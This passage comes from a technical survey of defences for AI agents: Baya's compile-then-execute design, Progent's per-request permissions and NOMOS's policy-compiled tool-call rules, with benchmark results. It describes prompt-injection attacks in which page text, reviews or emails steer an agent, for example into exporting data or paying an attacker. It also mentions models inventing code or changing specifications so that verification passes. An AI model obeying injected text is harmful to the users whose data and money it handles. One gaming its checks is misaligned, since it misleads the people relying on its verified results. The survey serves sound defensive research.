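A more demanding check, called Post2Exe, turns the `ensures` clauses into a program and tests whether it accepts results known to be right and rejects those known to be wrong. The `MaxCorrect` property would fail, because it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. On the harder set, 1,316 programs had a proof and passed the hidden tests, but 535 of them (40.7%) passed a full evaluation that included Post2Exe and a similar check on the preconditions. The other programs were apparently right, but their specifications did not match the task closely enough. A later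 change to one of these programs could introduce a bug without breaking the proof.

Post2Exe needs a supply of right and wrong results. Clover, a system published by Sun and colleagues in 2023, instead checks whether the program, its specification and a plain-language description agree. In one of its checks, a model writes a new program from the specification alone, and software tests whether it behaves like the original. If the original finds the maximum but the specification requires only a number of zero or more, the new program is unlikely to find the maximum, so the test would reveal the mismatch. But if the model misread the original request, the description, specification and program could all agree and still be wrong. Proofs about an agent's permission rules have the same weakness.

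### Keeping a proof about the real program

A model can also undermine a proof by changing what it proves. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) encountered this in *HarnessLLM*, a tool for Rust that shares its name with the system for writing test code. The tool uses Kani, a verifier that can check a function for memory errors and crashes across all possible input values. For each function, a language model writes the short piece of code that Kani needs to create these inputs and call the function.

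The tool starts from a library's existing tests. For example, a test might encode a list containing one empty value and check the resulting text. The model removes the check on the text, because the aim is to find memory errors, and replaces the empty value with a parameter. Kani can then try every possible value of the parameter. To check that the rewrite hasn't changed anything important, the tool runs the new code with the original value and compares its sequence of steps with the original test's.

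The code then has to compile. If the compiler keeps reporting that a type or function is missing or doesn't fit, the model may invent one. Kani can then check the compiled code, but the result applies to the model's invention, not to the library. So after each attempt, the tool looks for invented types and functions and tells the model to correct them. It also marks parts of the code that the model must leave unchanged, because models often break correct code while fixing an error.

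Wang and colleagues tried the tool on nine Rust libraries. From 494 existing tests, it extracted 294 distinct ways of calling the libraries' functions. It produced code that compiled for all 294, taking an average of 145 seconds for each. Kani's own generator, which does not use a language model, did so for 41%. The new code exposed six real memory errors, and five of them now have fixes.

Compiling is a low standard, and Kani's guarantees are also limited. Kani follows loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. If that number is too low, Kani can miss a bug, and if it is too high, the computer can run out of memory before the check finishes.

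## Web tasks written as a program before any page is read

An agent can constrain its own actions on a website by writing the whole task as code before it looks at any page. Ordinary software then runs the code exactly as written. No model is choosing the actions by the time the pages load, so text on the pages can't cause a model to choose different ones.

### How a page can redirect an agent

Most web agents work in a loop called ReAct (reasoning and acting). The harness shows the model the current page, the model picks one action, such as a click, and the harness carries it out and shows the result. This works on almost any site a person can use. But Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a single shop page can mix a seller's description, customer reviews and advertisements with the shop's own buttons. The model reads all of this text when it decides what to do next.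 If a review contains instructions, the model may follow them, and it usually acts with the user's login.

Piet and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In control-flow hijacking, text on the page makes the agent do something outside its task, such as sending the user's private data to a stranger. In outcome manipulation, the agent still does its task, but the text changes the result, for example by making it choose a counterfeit watch.

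Giving the agent well-documented functions instead of clicks does not prevent hijacking. An agent summarising the comments on a software project might fetch them, read an instruction in one, and call the function that deletes the project. Both calls are valid and both functions work as described. The attack works because the model chooses the second call after reading the result of the first. Piet and colleagues therefore propose that web agents should normally commit to a complete program before any results arrive, an approach they call compile-and-execute.

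### From a request to a program

Many of the same researchers, most of them at UC Berkeley, then built such an agent, called Baya. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*.

Before Baya can use a site, people write a trusted description of the functions the site offers. The entry for `search_products`, for example, specifies that the function takes a search phrase and returns a list of products, each with an identifier, a name, a price, a rating and whether it is in stock. It also specifies that the function changes nothing on the site, and it lists the errors that can occur. The function may use the site's own programming interface or a script that operates a browser, and the program that calls it works the same way with either.

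A coding agent reads the user's request together with these descriptions. It works in a sandbox with no access to the site, the rest of the web or the user's login. GitLab, a code-sharing site, has 1,028 functions in its programming interface alone, too many to read at once, so the agent searches a short catalogue and opens the full descriptions of the ones it needs. It then writes a Python program and tests that use mock data in place of the site's responses. After the tests, a separate engine runs the program on the live site.

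Suppose the user asks for the best-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200. A simplified program might look like this:

```python
found = search_products("noise cancelling headphones")
options = [p for p in found
           if p.price < 200 and p.in_stock and p.rating is not None]

if not options:
    print("No suitable headphones found")
else:
    best = max(options, key=lambda p: p.rating)
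    add_to_cart(best.sku, quantity=1)
```

In the program's data flow, names, prices and ratings from the site determine which products are in `options`, which of the two branches runs, and which product identifier goes to `add_to_cart`. The control flow is fixed. The program searches once, makes one comparison with $200, and adds to the cart at most once.

If the seller of a $2,000 pair writes in the product description that the agent should ignore the budget, the program still rejects the pair, because no model reads the description and the price is not below $200. If a reviewer writes that the agent must first export the user's order history, the agent won't do it, because the program has no export step and the engine cannot add one.

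A seller can still get the wrong headphones into the cart with false data, such as enough fake five-star ratings, and Baya is not designed to prevent this. Accurate data can also cause mistakes. If the search also returns a $15 headphone case with a perfect rating, this program will choose the case, whereas an agent looking at the page would probably notice that it isn't a pair of headphones.

For some tasks, a model has to interpret text from the site. For example, a program can't find every reviewer who thinks a headphone's ear cups are too small by searching for the word "small", because people describe the problem in different ways. The program can instead pass the reviews to a model that has no tools and store its answer in a variable. A hostile review may make that answer wrong, but it can't add an operation to the program.

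The harm a wrong answer can do depends on how the program uses it. A mistaken entry in a list of reviewers matters little. Piet and colleagues describe a program that uses a model to judge whether a proposed software change is valid and, if so, approves it. A single wrong "yes" could be serious, even though the program did only what its author intended. So even when the operations are fixed in advance, the arguments of tool calls still need rules, especially when a payee or an email address comes from a page.

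### Why error messages need restricting

Mock data can only reflect what the site's description contains. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples, the description of a wish-list function marks the quantity as optional. The agent's program omits the quantity and passes its tests, but fails on the live site, which requires one. The coding agent receives an error message and rewrites the program, up to three times.

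This message could carry text from the live site back to the model that writes the program. If the program tries to read a number from a product description and fails, Python's usual error message quotes the text it could not convert. If Baya passed this on, a seller could write a description that both causes the failure and contains instructions, which the coding agent would read just before writing its next program. The attacker would then have the same opportunity as in the ReAct loop.

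Baya therefore passes on only diagnostics that the trusted functions generate, such as a notice that `category` is not a valid search filter. It can also report how many results a search found, but not what they were. It leaves out values from the program's requests, because the program may have copied them from an earlier page.

The protection depends on the functions, because if one of them repeats a product name in its error message, untrusted text reaches the coding agent. Chow and colleagues count this as a breach of the function's description and do not defend against it. Even a restricted message carries a little information, because an attacker may be able to cause a failure and so influence whether the agent rewrites the program. *Trident* (2026), which describes an agent that can change its plan, counts such signals in bits and limits their total.

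A program is repaired only if it visibly fails, so one that runs to the end with a wrong answer goes uncorrected. DisCIPL had the same weakness with its 103-character texts. The coding agent also writes both the program and its tests, so if it misreads the request, the error can go unnoticed.

### What the experiments found

Chow and colleagues tested Baya on tasks from WebArena Verified, a benchmark with working copies of an online shop, the shop's management pages, GitLab and a discussion forum. They excluded 42 tasks that were ambiguous or impossible and 31 that involved more than one site, leaving 581. They compared Baya with two ReAct agents, one that used only a browser and one that also had Baya's function descriptions.

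| | Baya | ReAct with browser and functions | ReAct with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

The completion rates are averages over Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Baya's lead over the better ReAct agent was 22.9 points with Claude but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

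Much of the lead comes from the forum, where Baya completed at least 83% of the tasks with every model and neither ReAct agent completed half. On the other three sites together, Baya completed about 76% and the ReAct agent with functions about 72%. Baya was ahead there only with Claude, and was slightly behind with Gemini and about six points behind with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some shopping tasks are easier in a browser. To reorder an item, a person opens the order history and clicks "Reorder", but a program has to find the customer and the order, create a cart, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the order.

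Baya and the ReAct agents also differed in more than whether they planned first. Baya's models worked inside coding products such as Claude Code, tested their programs and could repair them up to three times, while the ReAct agents had a single run of up to 30 steps. An earlier version of Baya wrote its plan as a structured list of function calls, with a fixed set of operations for filtering, repeating and branching. It completed only about 59% of the tasks, less than the ReAct agent with functions, so planning in advance was not enough to improve completion. Completion improved when the model could write ordinary Python, which handles tasks such as combining several pages of results.

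The attack results come from a different benchmark, WASP, which has 84 attacks on GitLab and the forum. Here the researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table gives the share of runs in which an attack influenced the agent's behaviour, whether or not the attacker succeeded. In 252 runs of each agent, attackers achieved their full goal only about twice, both times against the ReAct agent with functions. The experiment shows that page text often influences ReAct agents, but it provides little evidence about how often such attacks do real damage.

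Baya's 0% is expected from its design, since the model that chooses the operations never sees the attacks. This is stronger evidence than 252 clean runs, provided the site descriptions and the restrictions on error messages are sound. During these attacks, Baya completed about 75% of the users' tasks, much the same as the ReAct agent with functions, while the browser-only agent completed about 80%.

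Another approach, Untrusted Content Masking, lets an agent work step by step but hides the parts of each page that outsiders can write. It also stopped every attack on GitLab. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 75.3% of the ordinary GitLab tasks, compared with 92.9% for Baya, and it was slower and cost about $4 per task. It too needs people to write rules for each site.

### How many tasks can be planned in advance

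Before Baya appeared, Piet and colleagues had estimated how widely the approach could apply. Six annotators judged whether someone could write the program for each of 860 WebArena tasks in advance, given only the user's request and a complete description of the site's functions.

- 699 tasks (81%) needed only ordinary code.
- 161 tasks (19%) also needed a model to interpret data during the run, for example to decide which reviews were negative before deleting them.
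- No task needed a new plan based on instructions found along the way.

The annotators did not run an agent, and no WebArena site has the complete set of functions they assumed. The forum's own programming interface has 16 functions, which are enough for a third of the forum tasks.

The annotators thought that about 16% of tasks on the four sites Baya used needed a model, but only 11 of 627 Baya programs (1.8%) called one during the run. Another 105 used approximate text matching, and the coding agent had instructions to prefer ordinary code. The annotators may have overestimated how many tasks needed a model, or some programs may have used text matching where they needed a model and got the wrong answer.

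The finding that no task needed a new plan probably reflects the benchmark's choice of tasks more than what people ask for. A benchmark needs tasks with a known correct result, which favours requests that state exactly what to do. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them" does not fit their approach. The emails determine the operations, so a program finished before anyone opens them can't contain the right ones.

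Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that tasks that can't be fully planned in advance are common in practice. Someone fixing a software fault can't know beforehand which files and logs they will need, and even a routine task can fail because a function has changed or some software is missing. They count only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular security benchmark, as needing a new plan or new permissions. A defence that never changes its plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still be of little use for open-ended work. *Trident* uses a looser definition and counts 20 tasks whose plan depends on data.

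*Trident* then presents a benchmark in which most tasks depend on content the agent has to read. In one example, a manager forwards a caterer's email about an event, and the user asks the agent to handle the email's requests and pay from the team account. In 18 of the 45 tasks, the content determines which actions to take and how many. In another three, the user says only something like "do what this email says". In 22, the request names the action and the content settles a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed. The last two are controls in which nothing depends on the content.

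CaMeL, an earlier system that also writes its program before reading any data, completed 7.4% of these tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when there was no attack, and no attack on it succeeded. These completion rates understate how well planning in advance works, because CaMeL also limits where data may go. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, it blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. Baya has no such rule. A program with branches could probably express the 22 tasks in which page content only determines a condition or a choice, but not the 21 in which it determines the actions.

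Trident's planner receives information about untrusted text only through a limited set of fixed answers, and the user must approve some calls. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's call. When the user approved everything, 14% to 28% of the attacks succeeded on the three tasks that told the agent to do whatever the content said. The difficulty with these tasks comes not only from the agent's design, because if a user asks for whatever an email says, an attacker's instruction in the email looks just like the instructions the user wanted carried out.

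Fixed programs can also fail on much simpler requests. Piet and colleagues describe a search for "COVID location tracker" that finds nothing because the project's description lacks the word "tracker". A ReAct agent would see the empty result and try a broader search, but a fixed program does so only if its author included that step. Piet and colleagues suggest that a program that hits an unexpected problem should stop and ask the user, or be sent back for a rewrite based only on trusted error codes. With the user's consent, it could also switch to the ReAct loop with fewer permissions, such as read-only access.

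### Describing a website by hand

Chow and colleagues had to write Baya's site descriptions themselves, and they couldn't just copy the documentation. The shop's documentation, for example, lists product options as optional, but adding clothing to the cart fails without a size and colour. They also wrote scripts that operate a browser for actions that the sites offered only through their pages, such as voting on a forum post. The reported times and costs exclude this preparation, and someone has to update the descriptions whenever a site changes.

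A model could explore a site and write the descriptions, but it would then read text from strangers. An instruction in a review might lead it to write a function that appears to fetch reviews but also sends data elsewhere. Every later program that used the function would also send data there, even if Baya carefully kept page text out of its planning. Piet and colleagues suggest working from the site's source code or from test accounts with known content, then checking what each function does before trusting it. They consider ReAct the better choice for sites that change often, exploratory tasks and work that spans many sites.

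### What separation saves and what it costs

Early work on planning before retrieval aimed to save money. In a ReAct loop, the model usually receives the whole history again at every step. If the instructions take up *p* tokens and each step adds *s* more, the model reads *kp* + *sk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens over *k* steps. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) replaced the loop with two main model calls. A planner writes all the steps at once, using labels such as #E1 for results it doesn't have yet. Software called the worker runs the searches and calculations and fills in the labels. A solver then reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. Over the two calls, the model reads about 2*p* + *ks* tokens.

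With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 300 tokens per step, a five-step task takes 8,000 tokens in the loop and 3,500 in ReWOO. A ten-step task takes 23,500 in the loop and 5,000 in ReWOO.

Across six benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it used 1,986 tokens per question, compared with 9,795 for ReAct, and its accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 40.8%. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each method to see why planning before seeing any tool results did not reduce accuracy. Faulty reasoning contributed to 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. After an unhelpful search, ReAct often repeated the same actions until it ran out of space. More of ReWOO's failures (29 against 20) involved a search that didn't return the information the plan relied on, such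 as a person's age from an encyclopedia article.

ReWOO works poorly when the planner has little information about its surroundings. Xu and colleagues give the example of a household agent that has to put a vase in a safe. The room has more than 20 drawers, shelves and cabinets, so a plan written without observing the room has to include a search of every one.

Newer agents save tokens by writing code that calls their tools. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from 2025, describes an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from a document store to a sales database. Ordinary tool calls pass the transcript through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens, while code sends it straight from one tool to the other. Code can also keep private data out of the model's input. The harness can replace customers' email addresses with placeholders and restore the real ones only when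 the data reaches its destination.

In the article's main example, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, largely because the agent loads only the tool descriptions it needs. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports smaller, measured savings. Calling tools from code reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on one internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

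These savings come without Baya's protection against prompt injection. Claude can read what its code prints and then write more code, so untrusted text can still influence later actions. Baya's protection comes from finalizing the program before the data arrives, not just from using code to handle the data.

Baya used an average of 1.37 million tokens per task, about twice as many as the ReAct agent with functions, because it searches the catalogue, writes tests and makes repairs before doing anything on the site. Writing a program costs $0.70 and each ReAct run costs $0.34, so a program that needs no model while running becomes cheaper on its third use. The time savings could be even larger, since later runs skip the writing and testing.

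*Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a system built for such reuse. An agent designs a workflow once and saves it as a file with blanks for the values that change, and later runs use no model tokens. But the agent makes trial calls to real tools while designing the workflow, so it may read untrusted data before the plan is fixed. People can still inspect the file before running it, as they can with a Baya program but not with a ReAct agent, which has no complete plan to inspect. For example, a reader or a static check could confirm that the headphones program contains no payment.

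### Workflows written by experts

A program written from a single request can include only what the request and the site descriptions reveal. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach at Alibaba by having experts define the workflow as code. The code calls a model only for limited jobs, such as interpreting an error log, and the model never chooses the next step.

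One of their workflows investigates servers that run out of memory. It copies the server's memory, which briefly pauses the server. Customers notice the delay if the server is still handling their requests, so the workflow does not continue until the server is out of service. Before the team added this check, engineers or agents copied the memory of a server that was still in service about six times a quarter. Afterwards, the number fell to zero. A model given only the request "find out why this server is running out of memory" might not include such a check.

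Qiu and colleagues also tested a workflow for planning trips within a budget and other rules. With Claude Sonnet 4, 35.6% of its plans met every requirement, compared with 18.0% for the best earlier system. Many of the rules were built into the workflow's code, so the researchers gave the same rules to three other agents as written instructions and compared them with the workflow on 100 tasks. The best of the three scored 24.5 and the workflow 37.2, which suggests that enforcing the rules in code helped more than stating them in instructions. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper defines the score as the average share of rules satisfied but reports much higher figures for that share elsewhere.

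The workflow did less well on rules from the traveller's request, such as a particular budget. It broke 336 of these, compared with 265 for the earlier system, because its hand-written checks mainly covered common-sense rules such as returning to the starting city. Experts can anticipate what all trips have in common, and a program written for one request can also include the details of that request.

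Writing a workflow takes modest effort. Three of the team's workflows had 87 to 332 lines of code, and a model can draft the code from a description. More than 90% of 53 workflows passed review within five rounds of discussion between a person and the model. The others either needed a way of ordering steps that the system did not yet offer or had contradictory business rules that their owner had to resolve before anyone could write the code.

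## Tool-call rules drawn from a user's request or a written policy

A program fixed in advance keeps hostile text from adding operations, but it works only for tasks whose steps a planner can predict. An agent can instead choose its actions one at a time while ordinary code checks each tool call against rules. A language model can write these rules from the user's request or from a standing document, such as an airline's customer-service policy.

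Permissions for ordinary software are a poor model for tool-call rules because an agent's job changes with every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its required permissions once. An agent may need permission to send email for one task, but the same permission may be dangerous during the next.

### Permissions written for one request

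In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes new permission rules for each request. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. The harness applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

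In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week". At first the model has only this request as input, so it permits a single call, a search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes allowing the agent to read recent emails, look up the user's Slack details and send a Slack message. When the lookup shows that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model limits messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows `send_email`, so the harness blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

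The updates are the weak point, because the model writes them after reading untrusted text. Progent has two protections against this. The model first decides whether the rules might need an update by looking only at the request and the tool call, not at the result. If it then proposes new rules, an SMT solver compares them with the old ones. (An SMT solver is software that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions.)

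Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that the rules *P* allow. An update from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that *P*′ allows no call that *P* did not. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. In the example, adding the email and Slack tools is an expansion, but limiting messages to `alice` is not.

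An injection that fools the model therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without approval. But the initial rules may already be too broad, and a user may approve a bad expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly points out that hostile tool results may loosen the rules through updates and that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

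With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The test harness approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check stopped nothing. The low rates are due to how well the model wrote the rules.

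Most of the reduction in attack success came from the initial rules, which lowered it to 2.5% on AgentDojo without any updates. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review would take little of a user's time. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

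### Rules compiled from a policy document

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a written policy instead. Its compiler turns the policy into rules once, and those rules apply to every conversation.

A NOMOS rule contains a condition, the tools it applies to and the policy sentence it came from. A forbidding rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks a call until its condition is true. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidding rule lets it through. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

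For the three customer-service policies in the study, people prepared 34 named conditions and the code that evaluates them. They also recorded which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. The model matches policy sentences to these conditions and tools, but does not write the code that evaluates the conditions. For example, it turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` while `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true.

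The compiler works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A model proposes candidate rules for each clause in the form "block when" followed by a condition from the list. Code then works out whether the rule is a forbidding rule or a precondition. In an earlier version without this fixed form, the model reversed some rules, so that they blocked what the policy permitted. The model's answers vary, so this pass runs five times.
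3. **Resolve.** Code checks every candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. A majority vote over the five runs then removes rules that appeared too rarely.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

During a conversation, software called the gate checks each tool call against a store of facts. Facts enter the store only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. If an injected instruction leads the agent to state that the user has approved a transfer, the statement has no effect on the gate.

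Each confirmation from the user covers only one attempt at a change. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried the same booking again, and the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then passed the customer to a human colleague. Yu and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that an agent's retries can drift from what the user approved, but here the rule prevented a booking the customer wanted.

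### Rules that cannot work as written

The most useful part of the study is its record of what was wrong with the model's raw rules. Yu and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, to write rules from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

The retail policy requires agents to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, which find a customer by email address or by name and zip code, so an agent under this rule could never have helped anyone. A human employee would understand that the lookup has to come first, but the gate applies the rule literally.

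Other candidates failed in different ways:

- The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. Some candidates also required it for eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so an agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status.
- Some conditions read an argument that the tool does not take. The model attached a clause about insurance to `update_reservation_flights`, for example, which has no such argument. These rules would have blocked the tool permanently.
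- Some airline candidates required authentication, although the airline agent has no tool for it.
- Some candidates covered every tool when the clause concerned only a few.

The compiler finds these faults with simple set operations. If a rule guards the set of tools *T*, and *E* is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the compiler replaces *T* with *T* \ *E*. This unblocks the two authentication tools and leaves the others blocked. If the condition reads the arguments *R* and a tool takes the arguments *Pₜ*, the compiler removes that tool from the rule when *R* is not empty and shares no arguments with *Pₜ*. For rules about confirmation, it keeps only the tools that change something. If no tools are left, it rejects the rule. These checks take milliseconds and need no model or solver.

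| What happened to the candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: blocked the tools that satisfy the condition | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: required confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument the tool does not take | 8 rejected | 1 repaired |
| Rejected: no tool could satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: covered every tool | 11 | 2 |
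| Rejected: too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with an identical rule | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

Static checks repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13%). The final counts of 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules understate the model's performance because most of the other candidates were duplicates across the five runs, which the compiler merged. Only 27 airline candidates and 3 retail candidates were rejected outright, including those that lost the vote.

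Yu and colleagues compiled a new set of candidates with and without the checks. Every rule could function with the checks, but without them, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not. One of the retail failures was the authentication deadlock.

Rules written by a stronger model still needed checking. A leading commercial model produced 91 candidate rules for the airline tools, and six of them read arguments that their tools do not take. One of its finished rules required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have blocked every call. The gate caught it by repeating some of the checks when it loaded the rules.

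A rule can also allow calls it should block if it gets an argument's name wrong. In tests on AgentDojo's office tasks, which involve email, calendars and files, the model used a condition that checked for an unknown `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is called `recipients`, so the rule never blocked an email. With rules like this in place, attacks succeeded in 14.3% of runs on Slack tasks, 2.1% on travel tasks and 7.3% on office tasks. After Yu and colleagues added a check for inactive rules and recompiled the travel and office policies, the rates were 0.0%, 0.7% and 0.0%, respectively.

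The checks examine one rule at a time, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules that each block the tool the other needs. They also can't verify that a condition matches the meaning of the policy sentence.

### Replaying recorded conversations

To catch rules that run but do the wrong thing, Yu and colleagues test the new rules on recorded conversations in which an agent completed its task without a gate. They count how many of the agent's tool calls each rule would have blocked. A sensible rule should block few of them.

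This method caught a serious mistake in rules for a telecom company. The policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed every static check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests (95.9%) in successful conversations.

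The same rule also prevented agents from restoring a customer's phone line while a bill was overdue. In this use, it blocked none of the 44 calls in successful conversations, so it appeared to be correct. The compiler therefore evaluates each pairing of a rule and a tool separately, which lets it remove the bad pairing and keep the good one.

The compiler flags a pairing of a rule and a tool when the rule would have blocked at least 90% of the tool's calls. None of the airline or retail pairings reached this level, although the confirmation rule blocked five of the six flight bookings in successful conversations. Most of these refusals happened because the agent made a second change after a single confirmation. With the gate running, the agent could ask the customer again, but a replay can't show this because the recorded conversation continues unchanged.

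A successful conversation can also contain a call that broke the policy without affecting the result, so a rule that blocks one of its calls is not always wrong. The replay can detect only rules that block too much, not missing rules or rules that never block anything.

### Fewer violations, and sometimes fewer actions

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because testing the compiled rules against themselves would not have been fair. They applied the handwritten rules to every call that changed a booking, an order or a customer's record. The agent was again Gemma 4. In the table, a safe success is a completed task with no violation.

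| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Task success, one attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Task success, all of four attempts | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Safe success, one attempt | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

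The size of the reduction depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The table assumes each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, violations without the gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, compared with 2.6% and 5.3% with the gate. On this reading, the retail gain in safe success almost disappears.

The airline agent's success rate on a single attempt did not improve by a statistically significant amount, but the rate at which it succeeded on every one of two, three or four attempts did. The small losses in retail were not significant.

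Some of the airline improvement probably comes from the agent making fewer changes. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requests that the policy prohibits and the agent should refuse. An agent that never changed a booking could therefore pass up to 48% of the tasks. When Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, the gate cut the number of changes from 413 to 28 across 250 conversations, and success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. The gated agent is better than one that makes prohibited changes, but this result does not show that it carries out permitted ones well.

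Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. One covers which payment method may receive a refund, and the other covers exchanging an item for the same item. When the compiler misses a clause, the gate allows the prohibited calls without warning.

The hand-written and compiled rules also shared a misreading of the policy, as a program and its tests can. The airline policy lets basic economy customers change cabin if they keep the same flights. Agents make cabin changes with `update_reservation_flights`, but both sets of rules block every call to that tool for a basic economy reservation. The hand-written rules therefore agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals in a replay of the airline conversations, including wrong ones. Yu and colleagues found the mistake only when they had another model review the refusals and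 checked its objections against the transcripts.

### Paying a bill without naming the payee

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent and NOMOS on the same banking tasks from AgentDojo, with Gemma 4 as the agent and as Progent's rule-writer. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote a one-page one for the bank, and NOMOS compiled it into three rules. The agent may pay only people the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. It may set only a password the user has supplied, and it may make only changes the user has asked for.

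| | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Sixteen of the 288 attacks on Progent succeeded, and nine of those involved the request "pay the bill, like last month". The request calls for a payment but doesn't name the payee. A model that writes permissions from this request has to leave the recipient open or fill it in later from what the agent reads. If an injected instruction supplies the attacker's account number, a payment to that account can satisfy the permissions.

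The NOMOS rule checks whether the recipient is in the transaction history, regardless of how the user phrases the request. The gate therefore allows a payment to the company that was paid last month and blocks a payment to the attacker, who is not in the history.

Three more of the successful attacks involved a request to pay the bill in a particular file. The correct account number appears only in that file, which also contains the attacker's instructions. NOMOS blocks the attacker's account, but the task fails because NOMOS also blocks the correct account, which the user has not named and which is not in the history.

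The comparison favours NOMOS in some respects. Its designers ran the test and wrote the bank's policy knowing what the attacks were, and they revised the policy once after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. Progent lets people add fixed rules that apply to every request, including lists of trusted recipients, but this test used only the permissions the model wrote. A list of approved payees would probably have stopped many of the same attacks. The test included only 16 user tasks, and the two systems' task success rates without attacks did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

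The 0.0% means no attacker received money or changed a password, but some injected payments still went through. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the transaction history. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the user $41,250 in total. The rule against changes the user has not asked for should have prevented these payments, but its code treats any payment to a known payee as requested. An attacker might also get into the history by sending the user a small payment first, which the AgentDojo attacks do not test.

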